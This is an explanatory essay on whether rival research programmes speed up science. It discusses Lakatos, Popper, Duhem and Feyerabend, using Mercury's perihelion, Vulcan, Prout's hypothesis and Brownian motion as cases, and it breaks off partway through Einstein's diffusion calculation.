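# Competing research programmes in science: does having rival theories at the same time speed up progress?

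## What is a research programme, and what would it mean for rivals to speed up science?

In the philosophy of science, a research programme is a series of theories that share the same central claims and that scientists develop according to a common plan. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave the term its present meaning. His favourite example was Newtonian astronomy. Lakatos held that the history of science is, and ought to be, a history of competing programmes, and wrote in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978) that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress". His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend advised scientists to invent and develop theories incompatible with the accepted one even while it succeeds, a practice he called proliferation. Thomas Kuhn, the American historian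 and philosopher of science, disagreed, arguing that most progress comes during "normal science", when a field takes one theory for granted.

Both views are hard to test as stated, because "rival" and "faster" can each mean several things and because the simplest account of how scientists test a theory doesn't include rivals.

### Why a failed prediction settles so little

That simple picture goes back to Karl Popper, the philosopher in whose department Lakatos worked. Scientists propose a bold theory, say in advance which observations would prove it wrong, and look for those observations. The method needs only one theory and one contrary observation. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, summed it up as boldness in conjecture and austerity in refutation.

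The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already seen the difficulty. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation predict what an astronomer will see tonight only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are, how fast they move and how the atmosphere bends their light. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. A failed test then has the following form.

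1. If T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

The inference is valid, and it ends at the third line. To conclude that T is false, the astronomer also needs the premise that all the auxiliary assumptions are true, which the failed observation does not support.

Copernicus's astronomy shows why this matters. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the course of a year. Copernicus published in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). In the meantime, astronomers could give up either the moving earth or the assumption that their instruments were good enough to detect the shift. The instruments were at fault, so anyone in 1600 who rejected a theory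 whenever its prediction failed would have wrongly given up the moving earth.

Popper knew about the problem, and Lakatos quotes him as denying that anyone can ever conclusively disprove a theory. To get round it, Popper proposed a convention that scientists treat the auxiliary assumptions as settled background during a test and blame the theory if the prediction fails. Lakatos replied that the background often has little support of its own, and that progress may come from overthrowing it. He proposed instead that scientists try replacing the theory, then the auxiliary assumption, then perhaps both, and keep whichever new combination brings the largest gain in confirmed predictions. Under this rule, scientists compare a theory with alternatives as well as with the facts, so somebody has to have thought of the alternatives.

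### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos thought that scientists commonly and reasonably decide which assumptions to protect, and he built the rest of his account on this. A programme's hard core is the set of central claims, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, that its members decide not to give up when a prediction fails. They change auxiliary assumptions instead, which make up the protective belt. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the hard core, and its positive heuristic is the guidance on which problems to take up next and how to amend the belt.

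He used to illustrate the ban in lectures with an invented planet that strays a little from its calculated path. An observation that conflicts with what a theory predicts is called an anomaly. The Newtonian responds by proposing that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. He calculates its orbit and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, works out where the cloud is, and sends a satellite to look for it. If the satellite finds nothing either, he may question the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts the law of gravitation, but each new explanation commits him to something new that he can check, and if a check succeeds, people will call it a triumph for Newton.

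The positive heuristic has a different role, which Lakatos illustrated with Newton's own work. Newton began with a fixed, point-like sun and a single point-like planet. That model broke his third law, under which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let the two revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but at first ignored the attraction between them. Next he turned the points into spheres, and the mathematics of this step, according to Lakatos, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. He began to look anxiously at the data only after he had added spinning bodies and forces between the planets. He made almost none of the early changes in response to an anomaly. He knew that each model was false and roughly what would replace it.

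Lakatos wrote what he called rational reconstructions, and he once joked that actual history is frequently a caricature of them. The sequence of models is therefore best taken as an illustration of how a programme can develop according to its own plan, rather than as an exact history.

If scientists may always protect the hard core, they need a way to tell a sensible defence from stubbornness. Lakatos does this by judging the whole series of theories. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not and if observation at least occasionally confirms one of these new predictions. It is degenerating if its changes only explain failures after the event, or if they lead to predictions that fail. The dust cloud meets the first condition for progress, because a satellite could detect it. Declaring that Newton's laws hold for every planet except the awkward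 one would not, because that removes the conflict by claiming less. Lakatos's historical example of degeneration is Descartes's physics, which explained planetary motion by a whirling fluid that carries the planets round. After Newton, Descartes's followers redescribed gravitation as the result of pushes from such a fluid, but in Lakatos's judgement they predicted nothing new.

Lakatos chose the words "now and then" deliberately, so that people could keep to a programme through a bad stretch, but he set no limit on how long the stretch may last.

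### What counts as a novel fact

Lakatos tested a research programme by whether it predicted novel facts. Stones falling yet again would not count in favour of Newton's theory, because everyone already knew that they fall. His main example, in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), was Halley's comet. By his account, when Newton published, most people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in ellipses and must therefore return. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, calculated that a particular comet would do so, and it returned after both men had died.

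Halley predicted only the year of the comet's return, and the comet's period is about seventy-six years. Lakatos embellished the story by saying that Halley predicted the return "to the minute", seventy-two years ahead. The example still supports his point, because neither of the other two ideas gave anyone a reason to expect that comet again.

Halley's prediction was novel in the plainest sense because nobody yet knew the fact. Requiring this of every novel fact would be too strict. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, and most people have counted that as strong support for the theory. Lakatos's collaborator Elie Zahar therefore proposed an amendment, which Lakatos accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows a known fact to count as novel for a programme as long as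 no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's hard core to explain it.

Zahar's version seems better because it excludes facts that the theorist tailored the theory to fit, which was the problem with after-the-event explanation. But it is harder to apply. Public records show whether a fact was known in 1915, while finding out whether a theorist had it in mind when building the theory may depend on letters, drafts and recollections.

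Both versions require that the programme's rivals not predict the fact too. Rivals are therefore part of how progress is measured, as well as a possible cause of it. If Kepler's theory had also predicted an elliptical orbit for the comet, the comet's return would have been just as impressive as astronomy, but it would have given no reason to prefer one programme over the other.

### One mind with several hypotheses, or several camps

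A scientist can entertain rival theories without belonging to a rival camp. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended this in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). He thought that an investigator with a single explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and starts to see only what suits it. He advised developing several hypotheses at once to avoid favouring any one of them. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure in which scientists list the alternative hypotheses, run an experiment designed to exclude at least one, and repeat the process with those that remain. He believed that this habit explained why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields. Duhem's problem applies to Platt's procedure, since an experiment excludes a hypothesis only along with its auxiliary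 assumptions, so the procedure works best where those assumptions are secure.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need to hear the case against their opinions from those who believe it and will defend it in earnest, not only from their own teachers. No single fair-minded person can meet that need. Lakatos and Feyerabend belong on Mill's side here, because a programme needs members who keep working on it after its early failures. Even Popper granted, in a passage Lakatos quotes, that without some dogmatic attachment scientists would give up theories before finding out how strong they were.

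The two arrangements require nearly opposite temperaments. Chamberlin's investigator should not be attached to any hypothesis, while committed rivals each favour their own, and any even-handedness in their community comes from the clash between them. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore weak evidence that the other does. For example, the fact that a careful geologist does better with four hypotheses than with one is little reason to think a field should maintain two opposed schools. Rivals also need not believe the theories they are committed to, since a scientist can pursue a theory just because it may prove fruitful.

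### What rivals might contribute, and what they cost

Three separate benefits tend to run together in the case for competing programmes.

The first mechanism is detection: a rival may reveal anomalies in the leading theory that the leading theory's supporters would not have found. Popper's example, as Lakatos reports it, was Newton's effect on Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Newton's theory implied small departures from those laws, which gave astronomers a reason to measure more finely, and the finer measurements decided between the two. The mechanism is clear enough, but the example is doubtful because Lakatos called it a myth that Kepler's laws had faced no contrary evidence before Newton.

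Rivals may also force a programme to develop. In Lakatos's account, competing programmes usually start out on different phenomena. Newton's theory of light as particles first dealt with refraction, and Christiaan Huygens's wave theory with interference. As the programmes grow, they begin to cover the same phenomena, until they contradict each other about the same experiment. The loser can recover only by producing a version that makes further predictions, some of which must prove right. However, Newton's planetary models improved steadily without a competitor, so a good positive heuristic may drive much of the development that people credit to rivals. Competition can also come too early. Lakatos wanted young programmes to be sheltered for a while from powerful established ones, which conflicts slightly with his wish that competition should start as soon as possible.

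The remaining benefit of a rival theory is insurance against the failure of the main one. Lakatos held that scientists do not, and should not, eliminate a theory until they have a better one. On his account, Kepler's ellipses were already evidence against Descartes's whirling fluid, but people rejected it only once they had Newton's theory. If that is right, a field whose only theory runs into trouble must go on using it until somebody builds another, which can take decades. A rival already under development shortens the wait. But developing a rival takes continual work, which provides this benefit only if the main theory runs into trouble and the rival turns out to be good.

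A rival programme takes people, money and instruments away from the leading one. If a hundred researchers would finish a piece of work in ten years, and output rises in proportion to numbers, then fifty will need twenty. But output is rarely proportional to numbers. Where the leading programme has more people than good problems, moving some of them elsewhere slows it very little, but where it depends on one large instrument or one long calculation, a split could be ruinous. The harm from dividing effort therefore varies from field to field, and within a field over time.

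### Faster at what?

One way to compare a field with two programmes to a field with one is by the time until the better theory prevails. This is probably what most people have in mind, but that time is hard to measure. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between waves and particles of light. According to Lakatos, physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. Either the experiment or the agreement could count as the end point. People can also usually tell which theory was better only afterwards.

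The other measure is the number of confirmed novel facts per unit of work, such as a researcher-year. Lakatos leaned this way when he proposed to appraise programmes by how many new facts they had produced. We can use this measure without knowing which theory will win. But a simple count gives a minor correction the same weight as the predicted return of a comet, whereas Lakatos thought that a few stunning predictions outweigh any number of routine ones. Because novelty depends on what rival programmes predict, the count can also fall when a second programme predicts some of the same things, although the field knows no less. Some facts also come to count as novel only later. Niels Bohr's model of the atom implied a formula for the light emitted by hydrogen that Johann Balmer had already found. Lakatos argued that this came to count as a new fact, about energy levels inside the atom, only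 after Bohr's programme had proved itself.

The two measures can also disagree. Newtonian astronomy produced confirmed predictions for about two centuries, but a better theory eventually replaced it. That period was very successful by the second measure but arguably a long delay by the first. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to stay with Newton for as long as they did, which suggests that being slow to switch is a fault only if a better theory was within reach.

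On either measure, to claim that rivals speed up science is to compare what scientists achieved with what the same people would have achieved without rivals. We can't observe that alternative, but historians can look at cases in which a rival appeared late, or hardly at all, and ask what changed when it arrived.

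## Can evidence count against a theory that has no rival?

If Duhem was right that a failed prediction doesn't reveal which assumption is at fault, scientists with only one theory may find it hard to learn that the theory is bad. Lakatos went further. He argued in 1968, and at greater length in 1970, that scientists can have excellent evidence that something is wrong with a theory and still have no good reason to drop it until somebody offers a better one. On this view, scientists can't correct the largest mistakes in their field at all without a rival theory. The orbit of Mercury, which puzzled astronomers for more than half a century, is a good test of the argument and partly supports it.

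### One observation and two theories

Lakatos argued against what he called the mono-theoretical model of criticism, in which an experimenter tests a single theory against facts that either fit it or don't. But the experimenter gets those facts from instruments, and needs other theories to interpret what the instruments record.

He illustrated this with an imaginary case. Suppose astronomers discover a large radio star with smaller radio sources orbiting it, and decide to use the system to test a theory of gravitation. The Jodrell Bank observatory in England works out the positions of the satellites, which contradict the theory. Nobody can see the star or its satellites, even with an optical telescope, so the astronomers rely on radio-optics, the theory of how radio waves travel and how a radio telescope receives them. They therefore face three statements that can't all be true.

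1. According to the theory of gravitation, the satellites are not at positions P.
2. According to radio-optics, a signal of kind S means that the satellites are at positions P.
3. The telescope received a signal of kind S.

The signal refutes whichever theory the astronomers don't take for granted, either the theory of gravitation or radio-optics. Logic alone doesn't favour either choice. In Lakatos's words, we propose "a maze of theories, and Nature may shout INCONSISTENT".

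Chemists had faced the same difficulty in practice. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5, and in 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But the figure refuted Prout only if the chlorine was a single pure element. Chemists believed it was pure because they had put it through every purification procedure they knew, and they assumed that such procedures would separate any two elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption. Atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions, and ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Stas had measured their average weight correctly, but chemists had been wrong to assume that their purification procedures would separate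 them.

Lakatos proposed replacing the mono-theoretical model with a pluralistic one, in which a theory that scientists use to explain the facts clashes with one they use to establish them. This describes both cases well, but it doesn't show that scientists need rival theories. Radio-optics and a theory of gravitation aren't rivals, because they have different subjects and could both be true. In Lakatos's model, scientists need rivals only to follow his rule of trying out replacements for each theory.

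More simply, the astronomers could also point the radio telescope at objects whose positions they know by other means and check whether it gives the correct positions. If it does, they have some reason to trust radio-optics and to doubt the theory of gravitation, although nobody has proposed a replacement for either.

### Refutation and elimination

Lakatos's main conclusion in 1968 was that refuting a theory and eliminating it are separate steps. A theory is refuted when it conflicts with evidence that scientists accept, and eliminated when they remove it from the body of science. He thought a refutation shows only that something needs revising, not what.

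Lakatos's chief argument was that every important theory conflicts with some accepted evidence from the day it is published. Newton's theory could not properly account for the motion of the moon in 1687. If a refutation were enough to eliminate a theory, he wrote, "we would eliminate all science instantly". He therefore held that scientists also need a better theory before they drop the one they have.

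In the 1970 paper Lakatos put this more strongly: "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." He now counted a theory T as falsified only if somebody had proposed another theory, T′, that met three conditions:

- T′ predicts novel facts, which T makes improbable or rules out.
- T′ explains everything that T had successfully explained.
- Observation has confirmed some of the novel predictions.

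A test then has at least three parties, two theories and an experiment.

The 1970 sentence is true by definition, because Lakatos used "falsified" to mean "superseded by a better theory". He half admitted this in a footnote, where he suggested that it might be clearer to say "superseded" and to call ordinary refutations anomalies. A choice of words can't show that evidence has no force without a rival. The 1968 claim, that scientists ought not to eliminate a theory before they have a better one, is more substantive. His argument that every theory has early troubles supports it only in part. It shows that scientists shouldn't drop a theory over just any anomaly, but leaves open whether a large, persistent and carefully checked one could be enough.

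### Mercury

Mercury's anomaly was persistent and carefully checked, but very small. The point of the planet's elliptical orbit nearest the sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round the sun. Astronomers observe an advance of about 5,599 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Most of it arises because they measure from a reference direction that shifts as the earth's axis wobbles. Most of the rest comes from the pull of the other planets, including about 278 arcseconds from Venus. The anomaly is the remainder, which is about 43 arcseconds a century according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024). At that rate the orbit would take more than eight thousand years to turn through one extra degree.

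*Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859 and put it at 38 arcseconds, and that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, with better data and calculations, arrived at 42.95 in 1882. Both men used only Newton's theory and careful observation, so no rival theory helped them detect the discrepancy, although detection is one of the benefits that people claim for rivals. Brownian motion, the restless movement of tiny particles in a liquid, may be a different case.

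In 1846 Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers in Berlin had found Neptune within one degree of the place he calculated. He therefore had good grounds when he suggested that another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit, was disturbing Mercury. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes what followed. Le Verrier set out the idea in a letter to his colleague Hervé Faye, who at once urged the French Academy of Sciences to organise a search. In December 1859 a country doctor named Lescarbault wrote to say that he had seen a dark body cross the face of the sun that March. Le Verrier reported the sighting to the Academy on 2 January 1860, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

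Le Verrier later predicted dates when Vulcan would cross the sun, and revised its orbit when it failed to appear. Two experienced observers reported it during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave didn't match. After photographing the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, William Campbell and Charles Perrine of the Lick Observatory in California declared the observational question closed. A calculation in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) suggests that Vulcan was never a promising explanation, because a planet with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass and a realistic orbit can't produce the displacement. Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might then have spotted it in antiquity.

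Other astronomers considered changing the law of gravitation. In Newton's law, the force falls off with distance to the power 2. The American astronomer Asaph Hall worked out that a power of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's motion. If the power is 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about δ/2 of a full turn on each circuit. With Hall's figure, that is about 0.10 arcseconds per circuit, and Mercury makes about 415 circuits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds a century. But Hall had chosen the power to produce this answer. His law also implied that the moon's orbit should turn by nearly 140 extra arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion ruled that out in 1903.

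Einstein got the right figure in 1915 without choosing anything to fit it. In his general theory of relativity, the extra advance on each circuit, measured in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the constant of gravitation, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. Scientists had already measured all of these for other reasons. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century.

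Even then, Mercury's orbit did not settle the matter by itself. Einstein's theory also implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight passing near it, and British astronomers reported the predicted bending after the eclipse of 1919. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that this result played a larger part than Mercury in the early debates about the theory, and that a few determined critics went on promoting Vulcan. Around 1919, most astronomers stopped believing that Newton's law is exactly true, though astronomers still use it for most calculations.

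Lakatos wrote that astronomers accepted the anomaly eighty-five years before they treated it as a falsification of Newton's theory. The interval was shorter, at fifty-six years if counted from 1859 to 1915, or sixty if counted to 1919. But he was right about the order of events. Astronomers knew about the discrepancy, had ruled out the best explanation of it by 1908, and kept Newton's theory until they had a better one. Einstein's theory met all three of Lakatos's conditions.

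His description leaves out how much the anomaly influenced astronomers before 1915. They took it seriously enough to organise expeditions and, in some cases, to alter the inverse-square law, which belonged to the hard core of Newton's programme. So the evidence did count against Newton's theory, in the sense that it gave competent people grounds to doubt it, though not enough to drop it.

The delay also does not show that more rivals in the 1860s would have shortened it. Hall's law was an alternative, but it made no progress. Einstein and several competitors, including Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström, were looking for a theory of gravitation compatible with special relativity, which dates only from 1905. An astronomer trying to replace Newton's theory in 1860 would have lacked most of what Einstein used.

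### The argument in odds

Probabilities make it easier to see what a rival contributes. Lakatos would not have put the argument this way, because he accepted Popper's view that every general theory has probability zero whatever the evidence. Many philosophers reject that view and compare two theories by Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the old theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true).

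Suppose scientists favour the old theory over a rival by 9 to 1, and an anomaly has a probability of 0.1 if the old theory is true. The anomaly's effect on those odds depends on how probable it is if the rival is true.

| Probability the rival gives the anomaly | Calculation | New odds for the old theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
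| No stated rival | 9 × 0.1 ÷ ? | unknown |

Depending on the alternative, the same observation can reduce the old theory to even odds, leave its odds unchanged or raise them. It can raise them because an observation that is unlikely if the old theory is true may be even less likely if the alternative is true.

In the last row, the 9 to 1 odds compare the theory with "some other theory", which includes theories nobody has thought of. To get the missing probability, scientists would have to average the probability of the anomaly over all these theories, weighted by plausibility, and they can't do that for theories they don't know. This is the best case for Lakatos's conclusion, because here the calculation can't be completed without a rival.

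The missing figure is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The odds therefore can't fall below 0.9 to 1, which leaves the old theory with a probability of at least 47 per cent. Scientists may also be able to make a rough guess at the figure. If they are confident that it is at least 0.3, the odds have fallen to 3 to 1 or lower. That conclusion is vague, but it means the evidence has counted against the old theory.

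The calculation also shows how the search for Vulcan, which astronomers carried out when Newton's theory had no good rival, later strengthened the case for Einstein's. Newton's law, applied to the known planets alone, rules out Mercury's extra advance. So if the old theory gives the anomaly a probability of 0.1, this must be the chance that some auxiliary assumption is wrong in a way that would produce it. Suppose an unseen planet accounts for 0.08 of that and everything else for 0.02. Once astronomers have searched thoroughly enough to exclude the planet, only the 0.02 remains. When a rival appears that gives the anomaly a probability of 0.9, the odds on the old theory fall from 9 to 9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or 0.2. The rival is now ahead by 5 to 1, whereas without the search the two theories would have been level. The figures are invented, but the point holds for any similar ones.

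A rival also needs some initial plausibility, not just a good fit. Hall had adjusted his law to fit Mercury's advance, so the law made the advance practically certain. But if astronomers had initially put the odds against such an odd exponent at 1,000 to 1, the fit would have lowered them only to 100 to 1.

### Testing a theory alone

Statisticians test single hypotheses every day, apparently without rivals. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of a result at least that far from 500 is less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that the coin isn't fair, without having any theory of what is wrong with it. This is a significance test, which uses only how probable the result is if the hypothesis being tested is true.

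Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, built a general account of evidence on reasoning of this kind in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). In her view, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Similarly, data are good evidence of an error if such a poor fit would have been very unlikely without one. Scientists who reason this way don't need the missing figure in the table. They break a large question into small ones, such as whether the instrument produced an apparent effect, and for each one they can say what would happen if the answer were no.

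A defender of Lakatos can answer that the coin test does use alternatives. Any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable if the coin is fair, including sequences with 500 heads, so improbability alone can't count against fairness. The tester looks at the number of heads because a bias would change it. That seems right, but "the coin has some bias" is an alternative that nobody has to believe in or spend years developing. If evidence requires only an alternative of this kind, that requirement gives no support to maintaining rival research programmes.

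Mercury's orbit shows how far the method goes. Nineteenth-century astronomers could know, without any alternative to Newton's law, that the law and the known bodies of the solar system did not fully account for the planet's motion. The discrepancy is more than sixty times the uncertainty in Venus's contribution, which is about 0.68 arcseconds a century, so errors of this size can't explain it. But the law could still be right if there were bodies they didn't know about. To count the discrepancy against the law, they also had to show that nothing else was at work.

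Lakatos described how scientists might come to count an anomaly as evidence against a theory that has no rival. They list other influences that could explain the anomaly, test them one at a time, and grow more confident that there are none as each test fails. He called the last step, deciding that nothing else is at work, very risky. Its consequences are grave because it turns a mere anomaly into evidence against the theory. His worry was justified, since an astronomer in 1845 who had ruled out every influence then known on Uranus might have blamed Newton's law, a year before Neptune was discovered.

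Mayo's approach therefore works well for narrow claims, including claims about instruments, and becomes weaker as the claim gets broader. The astronomers with the radio star can check their telescope without a second theory of radio-optics. They will find it much harder to show, by ruling out one influence after another, that a law of gravitation is wrong everywhere. A theory that gets both the awkward case and the old successes right would help them a great deal. Lakatos's claim is much more convincing when he applies it to the hard core of a broad programme than as a claim about testing in general.

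### Dropping a theory and holding none

A simpler objection to Lakatos's rule is that people sometimes find that a theory is bad and stop believing it without replacing it. For example, someone who concludes that horoscopes don't predict anything doesn't have to find a better way of predicting the future.

Lakatos came close to doing the same with Marxism. In his 1973 radio talk he listed its failed predictions: that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries' interests would not conflict. Marxists, he said, had explained each failure afterwards, for example by attributing rising living standards to imperialism. He could think of no striking Marxist prediction that had come true, and he treated Marxism as a clear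 case of a degenerating programme.

He named no better theory of history in the talk, yet near the end he repeated that "there is no refutation without a better theory". His past may explain some of his confidence. He had worked for the communist takeover of Hungary and later spent time in one of the new regime's prison camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science.

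Lakatos could reply that calling a programme degenerating is a judgement on its record, and that eliminating it is a further step. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that evidence can show a programme is doing badly even when it has no rival. Scientists must compare a programme with its rivals to decide that it is progressing, because a fact counts as novel only if the rivals don't predict it. But they can decide that it is degenerating just by seeing that its new predictions fail or that it makes none.

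Whether people should drop a theory once evidence counts against it depends partly on what they use it for. Lakatos's second condition requires a replacement to explain everything that the old theory explained. Newton's theory had a great many successes, and an astronomer who abandoned it in 1900 because its prediction for Mercury's orbit was off by 43 arcseconds a century would have lost the means to predict eclipses, tides and the return of comets. It made sense to keep relying on the theory while doubting that it was exactly true. People who use a theory with few successes lose much less by giving it up, so they can stop relying on it as soon as the evidence turns against it, even if some of them keep trying to improve it. A rival may help them decide what to work on next, but they don't need one to see that they should stop trusting the theory.

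## Did Brownian motion need a rival theory to become a refutation?

Astronomers found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit without a rival theory. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend argued that some refuting facts are harder to recognise. Scientists may observe such a fact and still be unable to establish that it contradicts their theory until somebody develops an incompatible theory, which they can use to work out what to measure. Lakatos made a weaker claim, because he allowed that scientists could recognise an anomaly before they had a better theory. If Feyerabend was right, a field may seem to have no anomalies partly because it has no rival theories.

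Feyerabend's main example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles. People had observed it for about eighty years before most physicists agreed that it broke the second law of thermodynamics as they then understood it. In *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, the philosophers Sirtes and Oberheim trace the example to the physicist David Bohm, whose unorthodox approach to quantum theory Feyerabend wanted other physicists to tolerate.

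### Must a new theory agree with the old one?

Feyerabend criticized a popular account of explanation that Ernest Nagel, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in slightly different forms. On this account, a new theory explains an older one only if the older one follows from it logically. A consistent theory can't imply something that contradicts it, so a new theory has to agree with any accepted theory it explains. Newton's theory would have failed this requirement, because it implied small departures from Kepler's laws.

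Feyerabend replied that evidence can't justify such a demand. At any time, scientists have checked only some of a theory's consequences, and those only to within a margin of error. Suppose a new theory agrees with the old one everywhere scientists have checked, but differs elsewhere. The existing evidence then supports both theories equally. If scientists still reject the new theory because it disagrees with the old one, the old one's only advantage is that it came first. Feyerabend considered whether generality or coherence might favour the old theory, but thought they usually favour the new one.

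This argument also applies to many bad theories. Anyone can write down a law that matches the accepted one in every case people have checked and differs from it elsewhere, and most such laws deserve no attention. But the argument does show that disagreement with an accepted theory isn't by itself a reason to reject a new one.

Feyerabend's more important argument was that scientists cannot make some tests of a theory by working only from its own consequences. They also need a rival theory that makes a different prediction about something measurable. A rule against incompatible theories therefore protects the accepted theory from those tests. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should test a whole set of theories together, each of which fits the known facts and contradicts the others. Proliferation follows from this, because scientists who want to test an accepted theory as severely as possible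 need its rivals before it runs into difficulties.

He also expected alternatives to make people less dogmatic. When a field has had only one theory for a long time, its members settle on one set of instruments and one way of reading them, put awkward results aside for later, and eventually find it hard to imagine that the theory could be wrong.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from allowing scientists to develop rival theories to requiring them to do so. Feyerabend wrote that empiricism requires a set of rivals to the extent that they provide tests which scientists could not carry out directly. Nobody knows in advance which rivals will provide such tests and so justify the effort spent on them. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether such tests exist, and Brownian motion was his evidence that they do.

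### Eighty years at the microscope

The Scottish botanist Robert Brown began to study the motion in 1827. He thought at first that the particles were alive, but then found that specks of inorganic matter moved in the same way. He even saw the motion in a drop of water that had been trapped in quartz for millions of years. *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses* (Mayo, 1996) gives a detailed history of the experiments.

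For decades experimenters looked for an outside cause. They tried light and darkness, red and blue light, magnetism, electricity, heat and cold, and they watched particles of sulphur, coal and India ink. In 1829 Michael Faraday told an audience that Brown had already excluded every cause people had suggested, including air currents, evaporation and the movements of the observer's hands. In 1863 Christian Wiener proposed that the molecules of the liquid were responsible. Other scientists ran experiments to refute him, and whenever somebody suggested a cause that didn't involve molecules, such as small differences of temperature, more experiments followed.

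The second law of thermodynamics, in the strict form that most physicists accepted, rules out any process whose only result is to turn heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work. For example, a ship can't drive its engines just by cooling the sea, even though this would conserve energy. A machine that did this would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, and a Brownian grain appears to be a very small one. A grain denser than water should sink, but it occasionally climbs. Climbing takes work, and if nothing outside the water supplies the energy, it must come from the water's heat.

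Feyerabend argued that to prove this directly, an experimenter would have to follow the grain's exact path, work out the energy it gained and the energy it spent against the liquid's resistance, and then show that the surrounding liquid had lost the same amount of heat. He held that such measurements were impossible. A rough calculation supports this. A grain with a radius of 0.5 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) does less than 10⁻²⁰ joules of work against gravity in climbing seven micrometres. Supplying that energy as heat would cool a cubic millimetre of water by roughly a billionth of a billionth of a degree.

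Defenders of the strict law also had other explanations. Sigmund Exner attributed the motion to small currents that heat or light set up in the liquid. If so, the energy came from outside and the motion did not violate the law. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, this was still the most widely accepted theory around the end of the century.

The molecular explanation also seemed to be in trouble. Karl Nägeli objected that molecules hit a grain from all sides at random, so they would have to move in a coordinated way to push it any visible distance. Experimenters who tried to measure the grains' speed got energies about 100,000 times smaller than the molecular theory implied. Both objections rested on mistakes about chance that physicists didn't fully clear up until 1905 and 1906.

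### What Einstein calculated

Einstein was looking for facts that would establish the existence of atoms, not for an explanation of Brown's observations. He worked out that if the kinetic theory of heat was true, small suspended particles must move visibly. In the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and a suspended particle differs from a dissolved molecule only in size. Suspended particles should therefore spread out from crowded places, as dissolved sugar does. The diffusion coefficient D measures how fast they spread.

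To calculate D, suppose a steady force F pushes every grain in the same direction until the resulting drift balances the spreading. Let n be the number of grains per unit volume, a their radius and η the viscosity of the liquid.

1. Friction limits the drift to a speed of F/(6πηa), so nF/(6πηa) grains cross each unit of area per second.
2. Spreading carries grains back at a rate of D times the gradient of n. At balance, D × gradient = nF/(6πηa).
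3. In the kinetic theory, suspended grains exert pressure as a gas does, equal to nRT/N. Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard chemical quantity. At balance, the force on the grains equals the pressure gradient, so nF = (RT/N) × gradient.

Substituting the third line into the second removes the force and the gradient:

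D = (RT/N) × 1/(6πηa).

The other half of the calculation concerns how far one grain gets. Suppose it takes k independent steps along a line, each of length s, and is as likely to go left as right. Its average displacement is zero. But its average squared displacement is ks², because the products of different steps are positive as often as negative and cancel on average. The number of steps grows in proportion to time, and so does the mean squared displacement. In terms of D,

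mean squared displacement in one dimension = 2Dt.

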